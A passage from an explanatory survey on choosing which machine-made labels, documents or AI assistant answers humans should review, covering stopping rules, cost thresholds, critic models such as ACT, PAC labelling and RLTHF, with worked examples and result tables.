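The score is the share of error removed minus *n*/*N*, the reduction expected from reading *n* of the *N* documents in random order. A reviewer who removes 60% of the error by reading 10% of the collection scores 0.50. Reviewers stop at different points, so the final score is an average over stopping points, assuming that the reviewer continues after each document with a fixed probability. For a collection of 1,000 documents and an average of 200 readings, this probability is 0.995. The score resembles the area under a correction curve, with extra weight on the early part.

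The main test used Reuters news stories, 9,603 for training and 3,299 for review, with 115 categories and two types of classifier. The table gives the scores for an average reading depth of 10%. A macro average is the mean of the scores for each category, so a category with 3 stories counts as much as one with 1,000. A micro average is calculated from the pooled counts of all categories, so large categories affect it most.

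| Average | Classifier | Ranked by doubt | Ranked by expected gain | Perfect selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macro | Boosting | 0.108 | 0.226 | 0.738 |
| Macro | Support vector machine | 0.352 | 0.531 | 0.760 |
| Micro | Boosting | 0.167 | 0.168 | 0.448 |
| Micro | Support vector machine | 0.325 | 0.332 | 0.506 |

The new ranking more than doubled one macro score and raised the other by half, but it hardly changed the micro scores. Across all collections and reading depths, macro averages changed by +2% to +402% and micro averages by −1% to +14%. The 402% increase is less impressive than it sounds because the score started at only 0.026 and rose to 0.132.

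Most of the macro gain probably comes from directing reviewers to small categories. In a category with 2 true positives, 2 false positives and 6 false negatives, correcting one false negative raises F1 by 0.128. In a category with 900 true positives and 50 errors of each kind, it raises F1 by less than 0.001. A macro average gives both categories equal weight, so a ranking designed for it will strongly favour the small one. In a micro average, correcting a false negative raises F1 by the same amount in any category. At the support vector machine's pooled F1 of 0.86, that was only about a third more than the gain from correcting a false positive, so a more sophisticated ranking could add little.

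An organisation should therefore choose its measure before it chooses a ranking. A library that wants every subject heading to be usable has a reason to adopt the macro version. A company that wants as many correct labels as possible can rank by doubt, which Berardi and colleagues note is identical to their method when accuracy is the measure. Macro scores also need careful reading, because the review set contained no members of 25 of the 115 Reuters categories, and F1 in such a category jumps from 0 to 1 when the last false positive is removed.

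Giving the program the true error counts changed the macro scores little (0.222 and 0.563), so the estimates were good enough. Marking the wrong labels for it raised the scores to 0.738 and 0.760. Improvement would therefore have to come from the error score, which was also the weak point in the worked example at the start. The boosting classifier made fewer errors than the support vector machine on the macro measure (0.392 against 0.473), yet review removed errors from its output much less efficiently. Berardi and colleagues suspect that its confidence scores were less reliable. A company that plans to review the output should compare classifiers both before and after review.

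All of these reviews were simulations in which the reviewer corrected every error and introduced no new ones. The simulations also measured the budget in number of documents, regardless of their length.

### Deciding when to stop

Lawyers in a court case and researchers writing a systematic review (a summary of all the studies on a question) need to find nearly all the relevant documents in a collection that contains few of them. They usually read the documents most likely to be relevant first, and aim for a level of recall (the share of relevant documents found) instead of a fixed number of readings. In *FAST2*, Yu and Menzies (2017) assembled four software engineering reviews whose searches had returned 23,617 papers, of which 259 were relevant. Reading them all would take 16 weeks at one minute per paper and 25 hours a week.

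Recall is the share of all relevant documents that reviewers have found, but they don't know how many relevant documents exist. One crude rule is to stop after 50 irrelevant papers in a row. In simulations by Yu and Menzies, this rule found 97% of the relevant papers in one review but only 76% in another, and it gave reviewers no way to choose the recall they would reach. To stop at a target recall, reviewers need an estimate of how many relevant documents they haven't seen.

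Bin-Hezam and Stevenson (2023), in *Combining Counting Processes and Classification Improves a Stopping Rule*, start from a rule that works as follows:

1. Reviewers judge the top 2.5% of the ranked documents.
2. The program moves a window along these documents and calculates the share of relevant ones at each point.
3. It fits a curve to these shares. The curve falls, because a good ranking puts most relevant documents near the top.
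4. It extends the curve over the unread documents and estimates how many relevant ones they contain.
5. If the relevant documents already found make up the target share of the estimated total, the review ends. Otherwise, reviewers judge another 2.5% and the program repeats the calculation.

The fourth step treats relevant documents as random events whose rate λ changes along the ranking, which statisticians call an inhomogeneous Poisson process. After *n* of *N* documents, the expected number still unseen is

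∫ₙᴺ λ(*x*) d*x*

The actual number could be higher than the curve predicts, so the rule uses a 95% confidence level. Suppose reviewers have found 90 relevant documents and the curve predicts 4 more on average. A Poisson count with a mean of 4 is at most 8 with 95% confidence, so recall is probably at least 90/98, or 92%, and a review with a 90% target can stop. If the curve predicts 10 more, the upper limit is 15, so recall may be only 86% and the review continues.

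Extending the curve is risky if relevant documents appear unexpectedly late in the ranking. Bin-Hezam and Stevenson therefore train a classifier on the judged documents and apply it to the unread ones. The program then fits the curve to the whole ranking, using human judgments for the first part and predictions for the rest. This takes no extra reviewer time. The table gives average results for a recall target of 90%.

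| Collection | Recall, original rule | Documents read | Recall, with classifier | Documents read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical reviews, 2017 | 100% | 28.1% | 98.9% | 15.3% |
| Medical reviews, 2018 | 100% | 29.3% | 98.3% | 13.7% |
| Medical reviews, 2019 | 99.9% | 28.3% | 99.6% | 22.1% |
| Enron emails | 100% | 42.5% | 97.2% | 8.8% |
| Jeb Bush's emails as governor | 100% | 5.9% | 99.9% | 2.8% |
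| Reuters news | 99.9% | 19.3% | 97.2% | 3.8% |

The classifier cut the reading substantially in every collection, and recall stayed well above the target. Searches fell short only in the Reuters collection, where 2 out of 45 did. In the Enron collection of 685,592 emails, reviewers had roughly 230,000 fewer emails to read per search. Still, stopping at exactly the right moment would have required reading only about 4% of the emails, less than half of what the improved rule required.

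The rule also tracks its target poorly. When Bin-Hezam and Stevenson lowered the target for the Enron emails from 90% to 70%, the version that uses the classifier's labels still had reviewers read 8.8% of the collection and find 97% of the relevant emails. One reason may be the size of the steps, since the rule cannot stop before the first 2.5% of a ranking, even if that portion already contains almost everything relevant. The results for the governor's emails are close to that minimum.

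Average recall can hide failures. A competing method called SCAL averaged 90.3% recall on the governor's emails, just above the 90% target, but it reached the target in only 22 of the 34 searches. A lawyer with one case needs the method to work for that case, so the share of searches that reach the target is more useful than the average.

The classifier can also cause a review to end too early. Relevant documents are so rare that an ordinary classifier may predict almost none among the unread ones. Bin-Hezam and Stevenson corrected for this imbalance during training. Without the correction, the Enron reviews stopped after 2.5% of the emails with average recall of 79%, and none reached the 90% target.

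Yu and Menzies use a different method to estimate how many relevant papers remain. Their program gives the unread papers provisional labels, fits a model to the real and provisional labels, updates the provisional ones, and repeats until the estimated total of relevant papers settles. With a target of finding 95% of the relevant papers, it found between 91% and 98% in the four reviews, after 500 to 1,180 papers had been read. These experiments predate current language models, and Bin-Hezam and Stevenson used a simple classifier based on word frequencies. Better classifiers may well reduce the reading further, but a stopping rule will still depend on how well they recognise relevant documents that nobody has read.

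### Relevance, privilege and the price of a mistake

A recall target gives all relevant documents equal weight and leaves out the cost of reading them. Both simplifications are hard to defend in litigation. A party to a US lawsuit generally has to hand over relevant documents but may withhold privileged ones, such as confidential letters to its lawyers. It may therefore need two reviews, one for relevance and one for privilege. Giving the opponent a privileged letter is usually much worse than giving them an irrelevant one. Oard, Sebastiani and Vinjumur (2018) developed a cost model for the two reviews.

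Suppose a lawyer's privilege check costs $5 and disclosing a privileged document costs $2,000. If the lawyer never errs, Chow's threshold for the check is a probability of privilege of 5/2,000, or 0.25%. The lawyer should still check a document that the classifier rates as 99% likely to be harmless, because the expected loss without a check is $20, more than the $5 check. Ranking by doubt alone, without these costs, would put this document near the bottom.

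Now suppose a junior reviewer can check relevance for $1 per document, and 60% of the documents turn out to be irrelevant. The company doesn't hand those over, so nobody has to check them for privilege. Checking relevance first costs $1 plus 40% of $5, or $3 per document, compared with $5 for sending everything straight to the lawyer. The relevance check is worth paying for even if the company doesn't mind handing over irrelevant documents, because it saves the lawyer's time.

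### Rechecking the reviewers' labels

Yu and Menzies also dropped the assumption that reviewers are always right. Following a 2017 study by Cormack and Grossman, they simulated reviewers with 70% recall and 70% precision, who overlook three in ten of the relevant papers they read. These mistakes also worsen the program's later selections, because it uses the reviewers' labels to choose which papers to show next. In one review, the number of papers read before stopping rose from 500 to 1,480.

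Their remedy is to recheck by disagreement. After every 50 new labels, reviewers reread the papers whose labels conflict most with the model's predictions. Most of these were labeled irrelevant, because reviewers overlook relevant papers more often than they include irrelevant ones. Yu and Menzies compared this method with a vote, in which two people read every paper and a third settles disagreements, and with a single recheck of suspicious labels at the end. The table shows recall and precision averaged over the four reviews, and the total number of readings across them, including repeats.

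| Method | Recall | Precision | Readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rechecking | 69% | 90% | 5,185 |
| Vote among up to three reviewers | 75% | 100% | 8,227 |
| One recheck at the end | 78% | 95% | 3,995 |
| Rechecking by disagreement | 87% | 91% | 5,980 |

Rechecking by disagreement raised recall by 18 points with 15% more readings. The vote took far more readings and found fewer relevant papers, although it removed all the false positives. The single recheck required the fewest readings overall, but it used a different stopping rule and its recall varied from 65% to 87% between reviews. With error-free reviewers, rechecking by disagreement raised the total from 2,950 readings to 5,136 and found no additional relevant papers.

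A simple probability calculation comes close to these recall figures. One reading finds 70% of relevant papers, a majority vote of three readings finds 78%, and a second reading of every overlooked paper brings the total to 91%. Multiplying each by the 95% target gives 67%, 74% and 86%, compared with 69%, 75% and 87% in the simulations. The close match suggests that the selection method worked well, sending almost every overlooked paper back for a second reading.

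The 87% estimate depends heavily on the assumption that each reading is independent, with the same 70% chance of success. A real reviewer who misunderstood the research question will probably reject the same paper twice. Giving the second reading to someone else would help, but both reviewers could misread the same badly written abstract. The estimate is therefore probably optimistic for real reviewers.

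## Human checks on labels written by language models

The document classifiers in the previous section had to learn from labelled examples. A large language model can label texts or pictures from a written instruction alone. Companies and researchers now use such models to produce training data for other programs, mainly because they cost less than human labellers. *ACT as Human* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of labelling a small photograph at 8 cents for a person and about 0.2 cents for the language model GPT-4o. The cheaper labels contain more errors, and a program trained on them learns some of those errors, so people check some of the labels.

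### How ACT picks labels for review

ACT, short for Annotation with Critical Thinking, works in three steps:

1. A language model labels every item.
2. A critic, which may be another language model or the same one with new instructions, looks at each item and its label and estimates the probability that the label is wrong.
3. People check labels chosen on the basis of these estimates, up to a budget of *B* reviews, and correct the wrong ones.

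The critic's estimate, written ε̂, is an error score. Lin and colleagues compare three rules for turning it into π, the probability that a person reviews the label:

- normalisation: π = *B*·ε̂ / (sum of all ε̂)
- exponential weighting: π = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ε̂ − α)))
- thresholding: π = 1 if ε̂ is at least τ, and 0 otherwise

With 1,000 labels, a budget of 100 reviews and estimates that add up to 200, normalisation gives a label with ε̂ = 0.9 a 45% chance of review and one with ε̂ = 0.1 a 5% chance. Exponential weighting with α = 0.6 and β = 10 gives the same two labels chances of 95% and 0.7%. Thresholding sends the 100 most suspect labels to people. It is the natural choice if the only aim is to correct as many labels as possible, but the selection probabilities matter when a program learns from the result.

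### Two measures of the gain

Annotation Quality Gain is the share of the possible improvement that a given budget achieves:

AQG(*B*) = (quality after *B* reviews − quality before) / (perfect quality − quality before)

If GPT-4o labels 90% of items correctly and review raises this to 96%, the gain is 6 of a possible 10 percentage points, or 0.6. Plotting AQG against the share of labels reviewed gives a correction curve rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Area under Budget Sensitivity (ABS) is the area under that curve, which equals the average gain over all budgets, from reviewing no labels to reviewing all of them.

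An ABS of 0.8 means little without knowing the best and worst plausible values. Assume that reviewers make no mistakes. Random order again gives a straight line, here from 0 to 1, so the area is 0.5. If they read all the wrong labels first, the gain reaches 1 as soon as they have read a share *e* of the labels, where *e* is the error rate, and stays there. The area is then a triangle plus a rectangle:

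*e*/2 + (1 − *e*) = 1 − *e*/2

When 10% of the labels are wrong, perfect order gives an ABS score of 0.95. Random order gives 0.5, so a critic that scores 0.725 is halfway between random and perfect. The maximum score drops to 0.85 when 30% of the labels are wrong, which means ABS scores from datasets with different error rates aren't directly comparable.

The area gives every budget the same weight. For a company that can check only a tenth of its labels, the AQG at that budget is the better guide, because the critic's ordering of the other nine tenths doesn't affect which labels get checked.

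### Choosing the critic

Lin and colleagues tested six language models on six datasets with known answers: everyday photographs (CIFAR-10), pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), photographs of 196 car models, tweets sorted by emotion, tweets sorted by irony, and yes-or-no questions about medical scans. GPT-4o supplied the labels. Asking critics to reason step by step before giving a probability was the best of four prompting methods on four of the six datasets.

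The highest ABS usually came from a critic other than GPT-4o, but on both the cars and the medical questions, only one of the five other models did better than GPT-4o at checking GPT-4o's own labels. On the cars, GPT-4o scored 60.6% and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 70.9%. The other four scored between 53.2% and 57.5%, not far above the 50% expected from random order. On the medical questions, 283 labels were wrong and people could review 283. They found 160 of the wrong labels with GPT-4o as critic, 170 with Qwen2.5-VL, and 149 to 159 with each of the other four, compared with 85 by random selection.

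A second opinion therefore helps only if someone picks the right model, and five alternatives have more chances than GPT-4o alone to produce the best result. Lin and colleagues recommend testing the candidates on a small set of human-labelled items, then using the most accurate as the labeller and the runner-up as the critic. They found this pattern in the same six datasets, so it still needs to be tested on new ones.

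A better critic may also cost more than it saves. For 50,000 photographs, Lin and colleagues estimate $4,000 for human labels alone and $600 for ACT with GPT-4o as both annotator and critic. Renting processors to run Qwen2.5-VL as the critic raises the total to $2,500. On this dataset, even the best alternative critic saved 113 unnecessary human reviews, worth about $9 at 8 cents each.

### Programs trained on the checked labels

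In their main result, Lin and colleagues report that programs trained on ACT's labels came within 2 percentage points of programs trained entirely on human labels on most datasets, while saving up to 90% of the human cost. They set the review budget equal to GPT-4o's error rate, the smallest budget that could fix every error. The table gives accuracy on separate test items, averaged over five training runs.

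| Dataset | Labels reviewed | All human labels | All GPT-4o labels | ACT labels, ordinary training | ACT labels, adjusted training | Remaining gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs | 11.5% | 88.7% | 81.6% | 85.6% | 88.0% | 0.7 |
| Clothing | 21.8% | 93.0% | 82.9% | 87.5% | 89.7% | 3.3 |
| Cars | 9.6% | 87.9% | 83.7% | 85.9% | 86.2% | 1.7 |
| Emotion in tweets | 18.0% | 81.8% | 79.0% | 80.8% | 81.4% | 0.4 |
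| Irony in tweets | 33.8% | 70.2% | 60.7% | 67.8% | 68.5% | 1.7 |
| Medical questions | 30.2% | 67.8% | 61.0% | 61.8% | 67.7% | 0.1 |

The gap is under 2 points on five of the six datasets. The 90% saving applies only to the cars, and people still checked a third of the labels on the irony dataset. The savings cover only reviews, and with GPT-4o's fees included, the saving on the everyday photographs is 85%.

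Much of the result depends on the adjusted training. In the version that uses thresholding, reviewed labels count fully and unreviewed labels count for a fraction λ. Lin and colleagues tried five values of λ from 0.6 to 1, where 1 is ordinary training. With ordinary training, only the emotion dataset has a gap below 2 points. Giving unreviewed labels less weight is sensible, but trying each λ at four learning rates also gave ACT more chances of a good score than the human-labelled comparison had.

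In the general version, the program divides each human correction by the label's probability of review, so that corrections to rarely chosen labels also represent the many similar labels nobody checked. Analysts do the same when they use human labels to estimate an average. But a label with a 5% chance of review counts 20 times if it is chosen, which makes training erratic. On the cars, normalisation produced a program that was right only 11.5% of the time.

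Thresholding avoids this problem but gives up the statistical justification, so the case for it rests on the experiments. Lin and colleagues prove a bound on how far the trained program can differ from one trained on true labels. The bound is proportional to √((1 − *q*)/*q*), where *q* is the lowest selection probability among the reviewed labels. Under thresholding, *q* is 1 and the bound is zero, even though wrong labels remain in the data. The proof assumes that errors in the machine labels cancel out on average, which can't happen if most labels have no chance of review.

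Those experiments also have weaknesses. The test set for the medical questions has only 262 items, so the gap of 0.1 points amounts to less than one answer, and accuracy varied by about 1.4 points between training runs. On the irony tweets, people reviewed 967 labels with GPT-4o as critic and found 376 errors, compared with the 327 they would have found by random selection. The program trained after this review still scored almost 8 points higher than one trained on GPT-4o's labels alone. Much of that gain might have come from reviewing any 967 tweets, but Lin and colleagues compared against random review only on the number of errors found and did not train programs on randomly reviewed labels with the same adjusted method.

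These tests didn't involve live reviewers either. The datasets' existing human labels served as both the truth and the reviewers' answers, which sets *d* to 1 and *h* to 0. The comparisons between critics come from single runs, although five repeats on smaller samples gave the same ranking, with most scores varying by less than 2%. The language models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones probably make fewer errors on these tasks. That would lower the review budget needed, but it would also make the existing labels less useful as a standard. If a model is wrong on 3% of items and the human labels are wrong on another 3%, half of the disagreements come from errors in the human labels.

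### Limiting the error instead of the budget

ACT fixes the number of reviews but not the error that remains. *Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic, 2025) proposes a method for researchers who instead need to limit the error, for example to at most 5% wrong labels. The number of reviews then depends on that limit. "Probably approximately correct" (PAC) means that with high probability, such as 95%, the share of wrong labels in the whole dataset stays below the chosen limit ε.

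The method needs an uncertainty score for each machine label. Experts label every item at or above some threshold, and the machine's labels stand for the rest. To find the threshold, let *L*(*u*) be the share of all items that have an uncertainty of at most *u* and a wrong machine label. If the machine kept all its labels up to *u*, this would be the error of the finished dataset. It can only rise as *u* rises, so the procedure looks for the point where it might cross ε:

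1. Experts label a small random sample of items.
2. For each level *u*, the program estimates *L*(*u*) from the sample and adds a safety margin, which gives an upper bound that holds with 95% probability.
3. The threshold is the lowest level at which this bound exceeds ε.
4. Experts label all remaining items at or above the threshold.

Suppose ε is 5% and experts have labelled a sample of 500 texts. In 15 of the 500, or 3.0%, the machine's label is wrong and its uncertainty is at most 0.2. Adding 1.645 standard errors gives an upper bound of 4.3%, which is below ε. Including texts at the next uncertainty level, 0.3, raises the count to 19, or 3.8%, and the bound to 5.2%, which is above ε. Experts therefore label every text with an uncertainty of 0.3 or more.

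The procedure checks hundreds of levels, but the proof needs the bound to hold at only one of them. Let *u*\* be the lowest level at which the true error exceeds ε. The guarantee can fail only if the procedure sets the threshold above *u*\*, and it does that only if the bound at *u*\* is at or below ε. The bound is constructed so that this happens at most 5% of the time.

The guarantee holds even if the uncertainty scores are useless, because bad scores only mean more work for the experts. The table shows how much work Candès and colleagues saved at an error limit of 5%. GPT-4o labelled the three sets of texts and generated its own confidence scores, and an older image classifier labelled the photographs. The last two columns are simple calculations of how many labels could be left to the machine, at an average error of exactly 5%, if experts checked items at random or checked the mislabelled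 ones first.

| Dataset | Error, machine alone | Left to machine, PAC labels | Left to machine, random order | Left to machine, perfect order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political bias of articles | 37.7% | 13.8% | 13.3% | 67.3% |
| Headlines on global warming | 24.8% | 28.1% | 20.2% | 80.2% |
| Misinformation | 18.6% | 18.1% | 26.9% | 86.4% |
| ImageNet photographs | 21.7% | 59.6% | 23.1% | 83.3% |

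The comparison favors random order, which here needs no safety margin and assumes that someone already knows the machine's error rate. Even so, the method clearly beats random order on the photographs, though it achieves little on the texts. Part of the shortfall comes from meeting the guarantee, and the rest arises because GPT-4o's stated confidence did a poor job of separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

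A fixed rule, such as asking an expert whenever the stated uncertainty is 10% or more, needs no sample of expert labels. On the photographs and on political bias, it saved slightly more expert labelling than PAC labelling did and kept the error within the limit. But the error exceeded the limit on global warming (10.1%) and misinformation (7.1%). Without expert labels, a researcher cannot tell whether the rule will keep the error within the limit on their own dataset.

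Better uncertainty scores substantially reduce the number of expert labels needed. Candès and colleagues grouped the political articles by how liberal or conservative their source was and corrected GPT-4o's confidence within each group, which raised the share of articles left to GPT-4o from about 14% to 17%. They then trained a program to choose between GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet for each article. GPT-4o alone saved 14% of the expert labels and Claude alone saved 8%, but the combination saved 42%. The program also learned new uncertainty scores, so the gain isn't due to the choice of model alone.

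*Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (2025) describes the guarantee as covering the dataset as a whole, which limits its use. Expert labels count as error-free, so they lower the overall error rate. For the political articles, GPT-4o supplied only 13.8% of the labels, so a 5% error limit on the whole dataset allows up to 36% of GPT-4o's labels to be wrong. The errors could also all fall on articles from one newspaper. A researcher who wants to compare newspapers would need a separate limit for each, and a separate sample to set it.

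The guarantee is also relative to the experts' answers, which may vary. In a test on protein structures, laboratory measurements served as the experts' labels, and the program AlphaFold made the predictions. Two measurements of the same protein typically differ by about 0.36 on the error scale that Candès and colleagues used. With the error limit set at 0.36, they could skip a fifth of the measurements. A stricter limit would require the predictions to match a measurement more closely than a second measurement typically would.

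*HyPAC* (2026) also divides labeling between language models and people while guaranteeing a limit on error. One method it discusses tests thresholds on a trial sample and chooses those with the lowest labeling cost that meet the error target, without a safety margin. This choice favors thresholds that met the target partly by chance, so the error on the remaining items can exceed it.

### Cleaning old labels or buying new ones

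When labels are training data, money spent checking an old label could instead buy a new one. *Clean or Annotate* (Chen, Yu and Bowman, 2021) compared these two uses of a fixed budget before language models were commonly used as labellers. The budget was 12,000 labels from crowd workers, enough to label 12,000 texts once each, or 4,000 texts three times each and take a majority vote. A third option was to label 10,000 texts once, train a model on them, and buy two more labels for each of the 1,000 most suspect texts. The most reliable way to find suspect texts was to pick those whose labels the model fitted worst before it began to memorise mistakes. The scores below are averages over models of different sizes.

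| Task | 12,000 texts once | 4,000 texts three times | 10,000 once, 1,000 rechecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 81.5 | 80.4 | 81.6 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 58.7 | 56.9 | 59.1 |
| Sentiment | 61.3 | 59.8 | 62.0 |
| Question answering | 28.6 | 26.9 | 29.2 |

Labelling everything three times was the worst choice on every task. Targeted rechecking beat labelling new texts by less than a point on each task. Repeated runs varied by about 0.5 points on the first two tasks, 1.5 on sentiment and 4.5 on question answering, so no single comparison is convincing, although targeted rechecking was ahead in all four.

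For one mid-sized model, choosing the 1,000 texts to recheck at random gave scores 0.5 to 1.4 points lower than not rechecking. Most of the randomly chosen labels were already right, so the workers confirmed them when they could have labelled 2,000 new texts instead. With targeted rechecking on the sentiment task, about 57% of the suspect labels were wrong.

Suppose each of those 1,000 rechecks collects two new labels, from workers who are each right 80% of the time, independently of one another. The new labels outvote a wrong label if both are right (probability 0.64) and a right label if both are wrong and agree (probability at most 0.04). Among 570 wrong and 430 right labels, the vote would correct about 365 and spoil at most 17. If only 20% of the labels were wrong, the same 2,000 new labels would correct 128 and spoil up to 32. Suspect texts are probably harder than average, so real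 workers would correct fewer.

Chen and colleagues found that the best way to split the budget on the sentiment task was to label 8,000 texts once and recheck 2,000 of them, which put a third of the money into rechecking. With language models, even more of the human budget can go to checking, because paying people for first labels rarely makes sense if a model's label costs a fortieth as much and is right most of the time. Checking then competes for money with collecting more examples to label, which may be cheap for product reviews and very expensive for medical scans.

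### Preference labels for training assistants

Developers train AI assistants partly on preference labels, each recording which of two answers to the same request a person prefers. A reward model learns from these labels to score answers, and the developer then trains the assistant to produce answers that score well. Language models can also supply preference labels, so developers face the same decision about which comparisons are worth a person's time.

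Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, use the reward model itself to find suspect labels. GPT-4o labels all the comparisons, and a reward model learns from its labels. For each comparison, the program then calculates

Δ = score of the answer labelled better − score of the other answer

The reward model estimates the probability that a label is right as 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ)). A Δ of 2 corresponds to 88% and a Δ of −1 to 27%. A low or negative Δ means that the label conflicts with the pattern the reward model found in the rest of the data. The program automatically reverses the labels with the most negative Δ, and people relabel the next most suspect ones. The program then retrains the reward model on a cleaned set, which leaves out many doubtful machine labels and repeats each human label four times. After several rounds on a quarter of the data, the final reward model labels the whole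 collection.

Xu and colleagues tested this on 161,000 comparisons of assistant answers and 93,000 of summaries. People labeled 6% of the answer comparisons (about 9,700) and 7% of the summary comparisons (about 6,500). The reward model's accuracy on new comparisons rose from 74.7% to 89.6% for answers and from 78.8% to 88.0% for summaries. In a separate test, they measured how often an assistant trained on the labels beat a version without preference training, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge.

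| Source of preference labels | Wins, assistant answers | Wins, summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with randomly chosen human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human labels only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

RLTHF beat the full set of human labels by just over 2 points. With 4,000 test cases, each percentage has a standard error of about 0.8 points, so chance in the choice of test cases probably doesn't explain the whole lead.

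It is less clear that choosing which comparisons humans label produced the gain. On the assistant answers, Xu and colleagues report that RLTHF improved accuracy 15.9 times as much per human label as random selection did. But the random version mixed the human labels into GPT-4o's without repeating the human labels or discarding doubtful machine labels. In another test, which started from the weaker GPT-4o mini, five rounds of the full method raised accuracy from 75.0% to 87.7%. Accuracy reached 75.8% with the same selection of suspect labels but no repeating or discarding, and 75.7% with no human labels. A fair test of the selection would give randomly chosen human labels the same treatment in training.

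Xu and colleagues altered the "human" labels before using them as the truth and as the simulated annotators' answers. They trained a reward model on all the original human labels and reversed every label that did not match its prediction, which changed 25% of the labels for the assistant answers and 20% of those for the summaries. Their reason was that the public datasets contain many mistakes, and the altered labels did train a better assistant (55.7% wins, against 51.0% with the originals). But the change also makes the truth easier for a reward model to learn, and it makes the simulated annotators more consistent than the real ones, who gave the opposite answer on a quarter of the assistant comparisons. A developer who sends the hardest 6% to real annotators should expect a higher rate of disagreement than that, because many of the comparisons that are hard for a reward model are probably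 hard for people too.

Another option is to send doubtful comparisons to a stronger model. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* does this during the assistant's training. The judge costs much more to run than the reward model, so it replaces the reward model only in uncertain cases. A strong judge can resolve comparisons that are hard for a small reward model, such as whether a long calculation is correct. It is less useful when the doubt is about what a particular group of users wants, because a developer can only find that out by asking them.

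## Choosing which answers of an AI assistant an expert should edit

An AI assistant that handles customer questions for a large online shop can write tens of thousands of answers a day, and experts have time to read only some of them. In *Edit Discovery in Human–AI Interactions*, Mirrokni, Kiyani and colleagues (2026) study how to find the answers an expert would change, which they call edit discovery. They want the edited answers mainly as training material for later versions of the assistant. Because the answers arrive in a stream, a program has to learn during the review which ones tend to be wrong.

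### Two error rates

Mirrokni and colleagues judge a selection by two rates:

confirmation rate = reviewed answers that the expert confirms / all reviewed answers

error rate among skipped answers = skipped answers that the expert would have edited / all skipped answers

In the worked example at the start, 140 of the 200 reviewed predictions were right, so an expert who makes no mistakes has a confirmation rate of 70%. The error rate among the 800 skipped predictions was 5%.

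The paper calls these rates Type-I and Type-II error, but statisticians usually divide by different totals. They define Type-I error as the share of right predictions that went to the expert (140 of 900, or 16%) and Type-II error as the share of wrong predictions that the expert never saw (40 of 100, or 40%). The selection can therefore miss 40% of all errors even when only 5% of the skipped predictions are wrong.

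The task is to minimize the error rate among skipped answers while keeping the confirmation rate within a tolerance ε and the average cost of review within a budget *B*. The experts share the budget, with no individual limits. The expert's version always counts as correct, so the model leaves out harmful corrections.

### The cost-adjusted threshold

Let *p* be the probability that the expert would edit an answer, and *c* the cost of reviewing it. Mirrokni and colleagues prove that the best policy reviews an answer when

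*p* > α + β·*c*

Suppose α is 0.1 and β is 0.1 per minute. An answer that takes one minute to check needs an edit probability above 0.2, so the expert reviews an answer whose probability is 0.3. A mathematical proof that takes six minutes to check needs a probability above 0.7, so the expert skips a proof whose probability is 0.6, even though it is twice as likely to need an edit. In those six minutes, the expert could check six of the short answers and make 1.8 edits on average instead of 0.6.

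β is the price of a minute of the expert's time, and it is zero when the budget covers every answer above α. If α were zero, the rule would rank answers by edit probability per minute, which is the usual shortcut for the knapsack problem.

The proof also shows where α comes from. Let *m* be the error rate among skipped answers under the best policy, and let λ measure how much the confirmation limit restricts the selection. Then

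α = (*m* + λ·(1 − ε)) / (1 + λ)

If the confirmation limit makes no difference, λ is zero and α equals *m*. In the example, 10% of the skipped answers would then be wrong. An answer with a 5% edit probability wouldn't be worth reviewing even if the review took no time, because removing it would slightly raise the error rate among the remaining skipped answers. A company that wanted to minimise the number of uncorrected errors, rather than their rate, would review it in that case.

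If the limit restricts the selection, α moves towards 1 − ε, the share of reviews that must end in an edit. It may not reach that value, because the limit applies to the average edit probability of the reviewed answers. With ε at 50%, reviewing an answer with an edit probability of 0.7 allows the selection of another with a probability of 0.3.

### When only a review reveals the truth

Unlike errors in a sales forecast, errors in an assistant's answers come to light only if someone checks the answers or, occasionally, a customer complains. A company can therefore calculate the confirmation rate from its own records, but not the error rate among answers the experts skipped.

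The same gap affects what the program learns. Suppose the assistant keeps giving the wrong return deadline for furniture, and the program gives these answers a 2% edit probability. No expert reads them, so the program gets no evidence that its estimate is too low. Its records still look good because the experts are finding plenty of errors in other answers.

### EDIT, round by round

Mirrokni and colleagues turn the threshold rule into an algorithm called EDIT, short for Edit Discovery via Iterative Thresholding. It starts with α at zero and repeats five steps:

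1. A batch of answers arrives, and the program estimates the edit probability of each.
2. The program finds the smallest β at which the answers above α + β·*c* fit within the round's budget.
3. The expert reviews those answers and edits or confirms each one.
4. The program changes α by γ·(share confirmed − ε), but never lets it fall below zero. The step size γ determines how fast α moves.
5. The program uses the reviewed answers to improve its estimates.

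Suppose α is 0.30, ε is 0.5, γ is 0.1, and the budget allows five reviews of equal cost. Six of the ten answers have estimates above α: 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. Setting β to 0.1 raises the threshold to 0.4, which excludes the answer estimated at 0.4. If the expert confirms four of the five answers, the confirmed share is 0.8 and α rises to 0.33. If the expert confirms only one, α falls to 0.27 and the next selection is less strict.

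For *T* rounds, Mirrokni and colleagues prove that

average confirmation rate ≤ ε + (1 + γ) / (γ·*T*)

With γ at 0.1, the extra term is 4.4 percentage points after 250 rounds and 0.44 points after 2,500. The proof works by bounding α, which rises after every round with too many confirmations. Once α passes 1, no estimate can exceed it, so the expert reviews nothing and α stops rising. α therefore never exceeds 1 + γ, which caps the total excess of confirmations over all rounds at (1 + γ)/γ. This argument needs no assumptions about the questions or the quality of the estimates.

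The guarantee limits wasted reviews but not missed errors, so a policy that reviews nothing satisfies it with a confirmation rate of zero. The average confirmation rate also gives every round equal weight and counts a round without reviews as zero. If an expert confirms all five answers reviewed in one round and reviews none in the next nine, the average is 10%, although every review was wasted.

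### Results on four benchmarks

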